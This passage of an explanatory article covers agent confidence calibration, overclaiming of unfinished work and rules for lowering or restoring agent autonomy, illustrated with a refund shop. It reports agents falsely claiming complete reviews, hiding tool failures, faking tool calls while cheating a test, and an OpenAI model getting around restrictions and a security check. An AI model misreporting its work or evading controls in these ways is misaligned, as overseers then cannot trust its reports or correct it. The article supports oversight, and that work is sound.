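The shop should therefore choose the way of asking for confidence that discriminates best, then rescale the answers. Choosing by calibration alone can lead to the wrong method. When Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates GPT-5.2 Codex gave before and after the work, taking the higher of the two gave better discrimination than taking the lower (AUROC of 0.68 against 0.57) but worse calibration (ECE of 0.44 against 0.32). Rescaling could correct the higher estimate's calibration but not the lower estimate's weaker discrimination. With only 100 tasks, the difference in AUROC may be partly luck, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison on its own claims.

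Better discrimination requires new information, which can come from training. Hathidara tested training that raised the AUROC of a small model's stated confidence from 0.46 to 0.85 on recorded shopping tasks, although step number and output length alone reached 0.80. A company that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way.

New information can also come from a check outside the agent. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. The average share of chains that ended with fully working code rose from 51% to 59%. Completion fell by at most two points when the researchers also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, so the check doesn't have to be perfect.

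### Have newer models improved?

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but it had not improved noticeably on GAIA's more open-ended research tasks and was worse there in some of the newest models.

Some of the improvement in calibration could come from higher success rates. An agent that always states 90% confidence becomes well calibrated once it succeeds 90% of the time, even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

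Earlier results also differed between developers. In a test of 1,140 short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. A newer model's confidence therefore isn't necessarily more accurate just because the model is more capable.

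Overconfidence in models released since mid-2026 depends heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on that task was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, the same model reported 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer. Models that reported such high confidence in the audit were right far less often than their confidence implied.

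In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then rate their own work out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The result for portraits would have been a poor guide to how far to trust the model's confidence on this task.

### When a correction stops working

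Rescaling works only while the error it corrects stays roughly the same. In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model's error changed little between two benchmarks of command-line tasks. Before starting the tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. Subtracting each model's error on the easier benchmark would have left an average error of only two or three points on the harder one. But using GLM-5.2's correction for Qwen3.5-9B would have left an error of at least 25 points.

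An agent's overconfidence can be stable on average but differ widely between kinds of task. Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence on every claim, and is right on 96% of ordinary claims but only 60% of claims with photographs. If a quarter of claims have photographs, it is right on 87% overall, so its confidence is only three points too high on average. A correction based on that average would lower its stated confidence to 87% on every claim, which is nine points too low for ordinary claims and 27 points too high for those with photographs.

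The shop can solve this by fitting a separate correction for claims with photographs, if it has checked enough of them. This won't work if the agent's errors depend on something nobody has recorded, such as an unusual phrase in the customer's message. In that case, the shop should base the agent's autonomy on the success rate for the whole group and ignore the agent's stated confidence.

After a model update, applying an old correction can also be worse than applying none. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated its scores by 20 points on average. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, underestimated its scores most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. On one run that passed 99.5% of the tests, Opus 5 estimated its score at 86%, and subtracting Opus 4.8's average error of 20 points would have lowered that to 66%. But when Opus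 5 tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, it estimated about 70% for work that scored below 15%, so the same correction would have been far too small.

These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers asked for the score differently in the two versions, so the reversal may be partly due to the prompt as well as the model. Either cause would have the same effect on the shop, because an update can change both the model and the prompts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its findings to the model versions and dates it tested, since developers' updates may alter calibration.

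After an update, the shop should therefore compare the new version's stated confidence with checked results before applying any correction. If the new version gets about 80% of claims right, checking 50 randomly chosen claims would estimate that rate to within about 11 points. That sample is large enough to detect a 20-point change in overconfidence, but too small to fit new corrections for each kind of claim.

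## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Suppose the refund agent pays a claim and reports that it checked the delivery record first, but the log of its tool calls contains only the payment and no lookup of the record. The refund may well be correct, because most customers who report a cracked kettle are telling the truth. But an employee who reads only the report will wrongly believe that the agent checked the record.

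An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own log shows it did not do, such as saying it checked a date in a record it never opened. If the agent had opened the record and misread the date, it would have made a factual error, but its claim to have checked would be true. Overconfidence is overestimating the chance that the work is right, whether or not the agent reports accurately what it did. An overclaim isn't necessarily a lie, because lying requires an intention to mislead, and a log records only actions.

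Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the mismatch with two yes-or-no judgements about each run. φ_exec is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

φ_exec < φ_report

An agent that fails and admits it gets 0 on both, so its report is faithful. Xu and colleagues use "unfaithful" to avoid the word "deception". *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had used "deception" for the same mismatch, though Guo and colleagues agree that the mismatch can arise without any aim to deceive.

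### Five reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents overclaim on long but feasible work. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code, one a collection of mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. All the tools worked, and each collection was small enough for every proprietary model to process at once. The prompt asked the agent to describe the scope of its review.

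To check what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as opened if a tool call returned at least one of those lines. This test is lenient because an agent could pass it by seeing one line of a long file.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the reports from these incomplete runs: 409 falsely claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, but only the first group, 52.8%, overclaimed in the strict sense.

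In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Claude Opus 5 did better in one run, reporting that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the unread ones as the main gap.

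The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The extra misses presumably came from the skipped files rather than the false claim, since an agent can't report a defect in a file it never opened. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. But anyone who read those reports knew that some files still needed a review.

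In a further 1,200 runs with six models, requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents raised the share of complete reviews from 43% to 68%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

### A track record built on reports

A supervisor who had only the agents' reports and counted every run with no admitted gap as complete would record 988 complete reviews out of 1,140, or 87%. The true figure is 366, or 32%. Agents had opened every file in only 37% of the runs where the report admitted no gap.

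More runs wouldn't correct this error, because they only reduce the effect of chance, and these errors are all in the same direction. With 1,140 runs, the usual margin of error around 87% is about two percentage points, so the supervisor would be very sure of a number that is 55 points too high.

The error also varies between agents, enough to change which one looks best.

| Model | Runs with no admitted gap | Runs in which it opened every file | Misleading reports among incomplete runs |
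|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 39% | 59% |
| GLM 5.3 | 79% | 40% | 65% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 47% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 80% | 18% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 33% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92% | 18% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 41% | 95% |
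| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97% | 22% | 96% |

A supervisor who relied on agents' reports would give more autonomy to GPT-5.6 Luna than to Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 completed the review almost twice as often. Opus 5 has the worst record in the first column because it admitted more of its gaps than any other model. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained explicit false claims, whereas Grok 4.6 mostly left gaps unmentioned and made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs.

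These differences reflect the scaffolds as well as the models. Each proprietary model ran in its developer's own scaffold, while the four models with published weights all ran in Claude Code.

The supervisor could discover the problem with a small audit. Of 50 randomly chosen runs in which the agent admitted no gap, about 31 would have unopened files.

The 80.4% figure depends on the AI judge. When Smyth and colleagues had it classify each report eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91% of the reports, and most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission. The judge could still be consistently wrong. The choice of tasks is a larger limitation. All five are long file reviews, and the researchers developed them by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Smaller and simpler collections of files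 did not reliably produce overclaims, so a refund that takes four tool calls may produce far fewer overclaims than a review of 240 proofs.

### When a tool fails

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2025, on 200 tasks that agents could not complete as instructed because of obstacles such as a broken file reader or a nonexistent document. When the file reader was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the task was to download a nonexistent document and then do further work, agents wrote a fake document and passed it off as the download in 45% of runs.

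GPT-5 never did this. It often wrote a substitute document too, but it always stated that the contents were synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. They attribute this to OpenAI's efforts to train the model not to deceive, which Smyth and colleagues describe as training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. One untested explanation is that the training may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped early on a tedious one.

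The instructions also affected how often models concealed failures. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Without that requirement, three models concealed 48–73% of failures, down from 88–95%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still concealed 25–50% of failures. If the shop makes its refund agent choose between "approve" and "refuse", it should add a third option for cases where the photograph won't load.

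### False reports in ordinary use

Experiments can show that agents overclaim under certain conditions, but not how often users encounter overclaiming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. It found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, for example by falsely claiming success.

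That percentage is a share of developers' complaints, not of agents' reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode. The number of false reports could be much higher, because a developer who believes a false report has no reason to object. Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment became less common overall, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of it. False reports may have become more frequent, or they may only have declined more slowly than other faults.

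Reddit users describe the same behaviour. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts and extracted 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling delegated work. In 10.3% of these, the agent had reported actions it never took. One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged. We can't infer how common each fault is from its share of the complaints. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which faults they had encountered, the answers bore almost no relation to how often each fault appeared on Reddit. The users also thought the most serious faults were the hardest to notice.

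Developers look for this behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which report its test results. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. A low score on a developer's tests would be encouraging, but the shop would still need to check its own agent's logs because its tools and claims differ from those in the tests.

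### Checking claims against the log

Checking a report means dividing it into separate claims and looking for log entries that support each one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) for thousands of real coding sessions, from a collection that Tang and colleagues also used. They distinguished claims about actions, claims about outcomes, and claims that the agent did not do something. The same method would work for reports about refunds.

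| Claim in the report | What the log should contain | What the log can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked the delivery record" | A lookup of that order before the payment | Whether the agent interpreted the record correctly |
| "I refunded $60" | A payment of $60 to that customer, with a confirmation | Whether the bank later rejected it |
| "I did not change the account" | No changes to that account | Whether something outside the log changed it |
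| "The customer is satisfied" | A reply from the customer | Whether the customer meant it |

Outcome claims need the most care. One coding agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. To support an outcome claim, the log has to contain the step that verified the outcome.

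Simple rules can match a claim to a named file or order number. For claims their rules couldn't match, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 67% of the claims, but the human reader found it for only 36%. (They chose the 99 to cover different verdicts, so 36% isn't an estimate of how often agents' claims are true.) An AI checker this lenient would let many false reports through, so the shop should use fixed rules wherever it can. The judge's task in OverclaimBench was easier because a program had already identified the files the agent hadn't opened.

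Even a perfect log can't show that an agent examined what it opened. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on one faulty proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The proof was in the model's context, so a log check would have supported the claim that the model had read it. Testing the agent on cases with known defects can reveal this failure.

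The agent also must not be able to edit the log. METR investigated OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The shop should compare the agent's log with the payment provider's records, which the agent can't change.

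### Are overclaims just careless summaries?

Poor summarising could explain much of the evidence. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them. Their reports mentioned about one action in eleven, so even an accurate report left out most of the work.

The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. For example, an agent might plan to edit a file, run the tests and fix any errors, but then skip the tests and summarise the work as if it had followed the plan. This could happen because the plan is still in the model's context and is easier to summarise than a long list of commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may well have believed the outcomes they reported, but the data can't show whether any agent intended to mislead.

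On this view, the remedy is better reporting tools. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports this with an experiment in which a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to look up values such as account balances using tools that always returned unusable data. When the tool labelled its response as an error, the model never gave a false report. When the label was "ok" but the value was missing or garbled, false reports were common, reaching 45.3% for blacked-out values. Overall, the model misreported 14.1% of the failed lookups. Requiring it to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering reduced this to 0.87%.

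None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues inspected included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. The shop should therefore check whether its own delivery lookup returns "ok" with an empty record before it blames its agent. Some of the false reports in this experiment would also have fooled few readers. For example, Sethi and colleagues counted it as a fabrication if the model repeated a garbled value such as "#Zx!!" as the account balance.

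Poor tools are a less convincing explanation for the OverclaimBench results. The tools worked, the prompt asked about the scope of the review, and each agent's context showed what it had opened. Careless compression also seems unlikely to explain why one proof was reported as 240. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete when the grader can't tell whether the work was done, but they did not test this.

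Prompting an agent to review its own history prevents some unfaithful reports. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on models' internal activations to detect when an unfaithful report was likely, then told the agent to compare its claims with the evidence. This reduced unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6% in three small models.

Whatever the cause, a company can avoid relying on the agent for facts that the scaffold already has. A program can count the files an agent opened and put "41 of 100" at the top of the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing the plan and the log beside the report, and marking any outcome the agent claims but took no action to verify. The shop could also make its payment tool reject any refund until the agent has looked up that order's delivery record.

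### Why a false report counts for more than an honest failure

Suppose two refund agents each skip the delivery check on 10 claims out of 100. The first reports every skipped check, so an employee can do those ten herself for $15. The second reports that it made all 100 checks. Without a log, the employee would have to spend $150 repeating every check to find the missing ten. If she doesn't, the shop will record 100 completed checks and may raise the agent's autonomy because of them.

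When an agent reports a failure honestly, the shop only has to count one more failed run. A false report also casts doubt on every earlier success that the shop accepted without checking, because whatever caused it may have caused others. The shop then has to check those successes against the logs or stop counting them, even if the cause was carelessness, which may be easier to fix than other causes.

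A false report gets extra weight because of what it implies about the evidence, not because of how much harm it does. An agent that deletes the wrong account and admits it harms the customer more than one that falsely claims to have proofread a letter. The shop should therefore also consider the harm when deciding how far to lower the agent's autonomy.

The shop also shouldn't penalise an admitted gap as heavily as a hidden one. If it compares agents by how many problems they report, it will choose the ones that admit the fewest, as the supervisor did in preferring GPT-5.6 Luna to Claude Opus 5.

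## When should autonomy be lowered, and by how much?

When its refund agent makes a mistake, the shop can pause the agent while someone investigates, or lower its autonomy level in one or several action classes. The choice should depend on what the mistake implies about the agent's future actions. Future harm could be much larger or smaller than the damage done this time, depending on how often the mistake recurs.

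### Five triggers

| Trigger | What it suggests about future runs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary errors | The failure rate in this action class may have risen | Lower that class once the errors pass a preset limit |
| One severe error | The same thing could happen again, and nobody knows how often | Pause that class until someone finds the cause |
| An action outside the granted scope | The agent may overstep wherever its tools allow it | Pause the agent, then lower every class with similar access |
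| A false report or concealment | The record behind earlier promotions may be wrong | Lower every class whose record rests on the agent's reports |
| A changed environment | The record describes different work | Lower the affected classes until new results come in |

Ordinary errors usually cluster in one kind of work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, therefore sets a separate failure-rate limit for each category of incident. If the agent exceeds the limit in one category within a set period, it drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category only. Repeated overrides by staff also trigger a review, which can lower the agent's autonomy.

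The shop can also lower autonomy by less than a whole level. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, claims become worth checking above $30 instead of $75, so the agent could keep refunding $20 mugs alone while an employee approves refunds for the kettles.

A severe error is weak evidence of how often an agent fails. If a shop's agent refunds $6,000 instead of $60, it has made only one mistake. The shop should pause it because nobody yet knows the cause, and if the payment tool misreads decimal points, the next refund could be wrong in the same way. Once the shop has found and fixed such a fault, it can restore the agent's previous level of autonomy fairly quickly. If it can't explain the error, it should require approval for payments.

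Someone has to decide what the agent does during an investigation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes one rule for this. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Actions outside the granted scope need a wider response because, as Zhang and colleagues found, an agent's success rate doesn't predict them. How wide depends on the cause. If the shop's instructions were vague, it can rewrite them and lower autonomy for one class for a while. If the agent worked around a control that had blocked it, the shop has to doubt every other limit that depends on similar controls. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes withdrawing permissions at once from a whole chain of agents that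 delegate work to one another if monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. That would stop a compromised agent from acting through the others, but a single false alarm would also stop all their work.

False reports are common enough in long file reviews that the shop should expect to find some. When it does, requiring the employee to approve the agent's refunds helps only if she can see the log. Otherwise she will base her decisions on the same unreliable reports.

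A changed environment needn't involve any fault in the agent. The shop may have a new returns policy, or fraudsters may have learned which photographs work. (A new model or scaffold changes the agent itself and raises further questions.)

In each case, the level should drop far enough that a working safeguard can catch the agent's next mistake before it takes effect. Requiring an employee's approval is enough if she would have caught the error. If she approved the faulty refunds herself, requiring her approval changes nothing, and the agent should only advise until the shop has a better check.

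### Why trust should fall faster than it rises

Suppose a sound refund agent fails on 1% of claims and a degraded one on 5%, and the shop doesn't know which it has. Each checked claim changes the odds that the agent is degraded:

new odds = old odds × P(outcome if degraded) / P(outcome if sound)

A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.01, so it raises the odds fivefold. A correct refund has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it lowers the odds by only 4%. Offsetting one failure takes 39 correct refunds, because (0.95/0.99)³⁹ is about one fifth.

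This asymmetry exists because failures are rare, not because of pessimism about the agent. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, offsetting one failure would take about 400 clean runs, but with rates of 10% and 50% it would take only three. A sound agent also regains trust through its ordinary work. If it gets 99 claims right and one wrong, the odds that it is degraded fall about twelvefold overall.

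To turn the odds into a decision, the shop needs a starting estimate of the chance that the agent is degraded, and the cost of being wrong. Suppose the estimate is 5%. One failure raises it to 21%, and a second in a row raises it to 57%. On $60 kettles, a $1.50 check pays for itself once the chance of degradation exceeds 37.5%, because the expected failure rate is then above 2.5%, and 2.5% of $60 is $1.50. The shop should therefore accept the first failure and start checking after the second.

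Checking every claim also produces evidence faster. If the shop audits only 5% of refunds, the shop will need about 780 refunds to collect 39 clean results. An employee who approves every refund can collect them from the next 39, at a cost of $58.50.

By the same calculation, one false report can justify a larger cut in autonomy than one wrong refund. Suppose, for illustration, that a trustworthy agent conceals a failure once in 10,000 runs and an untrustworthy one does so once in 100. A single concealed failure then multiplies the odds that the agent is untrustworthy by 100, which raises a 5% probability to 84%. It would take more than 460 runs without another concealed failure to bring the probability back to 5%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured for a refund agent.

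When several failures have a common cause, the shop should treat them as one fault but still count every loss. If ten wrong refunds all come from one misread clause, it should multiply the odds by five only once, because doing so for each refund would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Demoting sound agents by chance

A shop that reacts to every failure will soon demote a good agent. If a rule lowers an agent's level after two failures in any block of 50 claims, an agent with a 1% failure rate will trigger it in 9% of blocks. If that agent handles 3,000 claims a month, or 60 blocks, it has a 99.6% chance of at least one demotion in the first month.

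False alarms cost money. Checking 3,000 kettle refunds costs $4,500, while an agent that fails 1% of the time makes errors that cost about $1,800. Staff may also learn to ignore the rule if false alarms are frequent.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the shop choose its error rates in advance. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts it to AI agents. The shop sets α, the chance of wrongly demoting a sound agent, and β, the chance of passing a degraded one. It starts at 1 and, after each checked claim, multiplies by the same ratio as before: 5 for a failure, about 0.96 for a success. It stops when the running product reaches either limit:

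- at (1 − β)/α or above, lower the agent's level
- at β/(1 − α) or below, treat the agent as sound

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. Two failures are enough for a demotion only if both occur within the first nine claims, and three only if all occur within the first 49. An agent passes if its first 55 refunds are correct. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 80 claims if the agent is sound and about 60 if it is degraded. A test with a fixed number of claims would need 132 for the same error rates.

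In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models and three kinds of task, the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs. The size of the reduction depends on how far the agent's real success rate is from the threshold.

Until the product reaches a limit, the shop doesn't know enough to decide. For fixed-size tests, Bhardwaj calls this verdict "inconclusive". An agent that needs an 85% success rate and gets 45 out of 50 runs right (90%) receives this verdict. At the same success rate, 100 runs are still too few, but 200 are enough for a pass.

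The 5% false-alarm rate is per test, and monitoring requires many tests. The shop would complete about 37 a month on a sound agent and could expect up to two false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate, α, to 0.1% raises the upper limit to 900, so a demotion takes at least five failures. The shop should then see less than one false alarm in two years, but it would need roughly 150 claims to detect a degraded agent. At 3,000 claims a month, detection would take about a day and a half, which is probably acceptable for kettle claims but much too slow for account deletion.

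Another approach is to run one test for the whole deployment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm that averages likelihood ratios over many possible failure rates above a reference value. The chance of any false alarm during the monitored period stays below a chosen limit as long as each run's probability of failure, given the earlier runs, is no higher than the reference value. The runs don't have to be independent.

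In a single long test, old successes can delay the alarm. With the two failure rates used above and an alarm limit of 20, an agent that degraded after 300 clean claims would typically need about 370 more claims to trigger it. Cumulative sum charts, a standard tool of factory quality control, avoid this by never letting the running product fall below 1. They react faster but will eventually raise a false alarm about any sound agent.

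### What published rules do

Published rules for lowering autonomy mostly rely on simpler thresholds. The Security Autonomy Matrix, by the cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser, is a table with one row for each workflow where an agent's mistakes would be serious. Each row lists the agent's autonomy level for each kind of action, the person accountable, the points where someone must approve, the remaining risk, the events that would reopen the decision, and an expiry date.

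In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails loses autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A person can apply that rule without statistics, but its effect depends on how many messages the agent removes. If 1% of its removals are wrong, the agent has a 2% chance of reaching the threshold in a quarter with 20 removals and a 60% chance in one with 200. If 5% are wrong, it still has a 74% chance of staying below the threshold in a quarter with 20 removals. A team that uses such a count should base the threshold on the number of actions it expects.

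A threshold works only if somebody notices the errors, and the expiry date is there in case nobody does. When a row expires, every action the agent could take alone needs approval again until the accountable person reviews the recent record and renews the permission. Neglect therefore reduces the agent's autonomy, and a named person receives the approval requests.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, automates more of the process. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, weighting accuracy at 25%, efficiency at 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list data. In the top tier, which starts at 91 points, an agent has full access and people audit its work afterwards.

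This design promotes agents slowly but demotes them immediately. To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score above the promotion threshold, which is five points above the tier's lower limit, for the whole 50-action window. It loses the tier when its score falls to the lower limit. The five-point gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. An agent also moves down at once if its safety score falls below a fixed minimum or the system detects an injected instruction. Failures in which the agent was overconfident carry twice the usual penalty.

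AWS presents this as a pattern for customers to build with its products and reports no results. If the other four scores stay at 100, accuracy can fall to 64% before the total drops to 91, so an agent could get a third of its refunds wrong and stay in the top tier. Fifty clean actions are also a weak basis for full access, because they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives a reason to avoid such totals. In its example, a trading agent has earned the right to trade small amounts of easily sold assets but still shouldn't borrow money or transfer funds. The paper allows demotion to be faster than promotion, and suggests waiting periods to prevent rapid changes in either direction.

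Other designs build the asymmetry into how they calculate trust. In *AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions, each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between an agent's trust score and the maximum of 1, while each anomaly removes 30% of the score. From the starting score of 0.8, one anomaly lowers it to 0.56, and returning to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes. After a second consecutive anomaly the agent can no longer change data, and after a third the system isolates it. When the developers varied the settings, the system isolated agents after as few as one anomaly or as many as ten, so its strictness depends largely on the numbers chosen.

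A rule that reacts only to sudden drops can miss a gradual decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) examines a rule that lowers an agent's level when its score falls by more than a set amount within a single interval. If the score declines in smaller steps, the level never changes, however low the score gets. A sequential test can catch such a decline because it adds up evidence from many runs.

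Some designs also separate who may lower a level from who may raise it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), software demotes an agent in a particular skill as soon as quality drops, but a promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) has a similar rule, but demotion is automatic only after a severe regression. This arrangement suits the shop because a mistaken promotion is harder to notice than a mistaken demotion.

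### Restoring access after a pause

A paused agent produces no new work to judge it by, so the evidence for restoring it has to come from repairs and tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates this. OpenAI had given its own staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. In another, it got past a security check that had blocked it and told the user what it was doing.

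OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. Approving actions one at a time did not reliably prevent it either, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model entirely instead of restricting one kind of action.

It then turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause the session until the user has looked at it, and it made sessions easier for users to inspect.

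OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is reasonable evidence for limited access under monitoring, but not for much more. OpenAI assessed its own repairs and gave neither the number of replays nor the share of actions caught. A replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a replay without problems may mean only that the model acted differently this time. We also don't know how much the model did during the several weeks without a serious incident. OpenAI began another pause in September and resumed training 11 days later, after it had teams of agents try to break out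 of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The refund shop could follow the same order on a smaller scale. After fixing the cause, it would replay each failed claim several times, along with new claims of the same type, since a repair may work only on the cases that prompted it. If the agent passes, it could go back to paying refunds with approval, and the shop could use a sequential test to decide when the agent may pay them alone again.

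### How agents treat teammates that fail

AI agents that work in teams also have to decide how far to trust each other. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this trust with a survival game in which each of four players knows the answer to one puzzle and the team needs all four answers to escape. Checking a teammate's puzzle costs a coin. A player who submits a wrong answer dies, and if nobody submits an answer, the game eliminates a player at random. The model being tested controlled three players, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong. Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games.

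When the scripted teammate was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. When the teammate failed in the first game and was then right ten times in a row, Opus 4.6 averaged 2.1 checks over those ten games. Models checked a teammate with a clean record less within a few games. After a first-game failure, their checking fell only gradually, and for most models it did not fall to the same level.

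The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After failures in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate's puzzle. When the two failures came in games one and five, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure. Simply counting failures would result in equal trust in both teammates, and giving recent failures more weight would result in more distrust of the second. Chen suggests that the models carry trust forward as a short story about the teammate, in which two failures look like a pattern only when they occur close together.

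These results describe how six models behaved in a game with simple arithmetic puzzles, over five or ten series of games per condition. They don't show how quickly a supervisor should restore trust after a failure. But they matter to organizations that have one agent check another, because the checker may stay suspicious longer than the evidence warrants or overlook failures that are spread out. Constant checking was no safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates almost six times per game even when the scripted teammate was always right. In the games with failures, it survived least often of the six models, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody had submitted an answer.

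## What can change when a model is updated?

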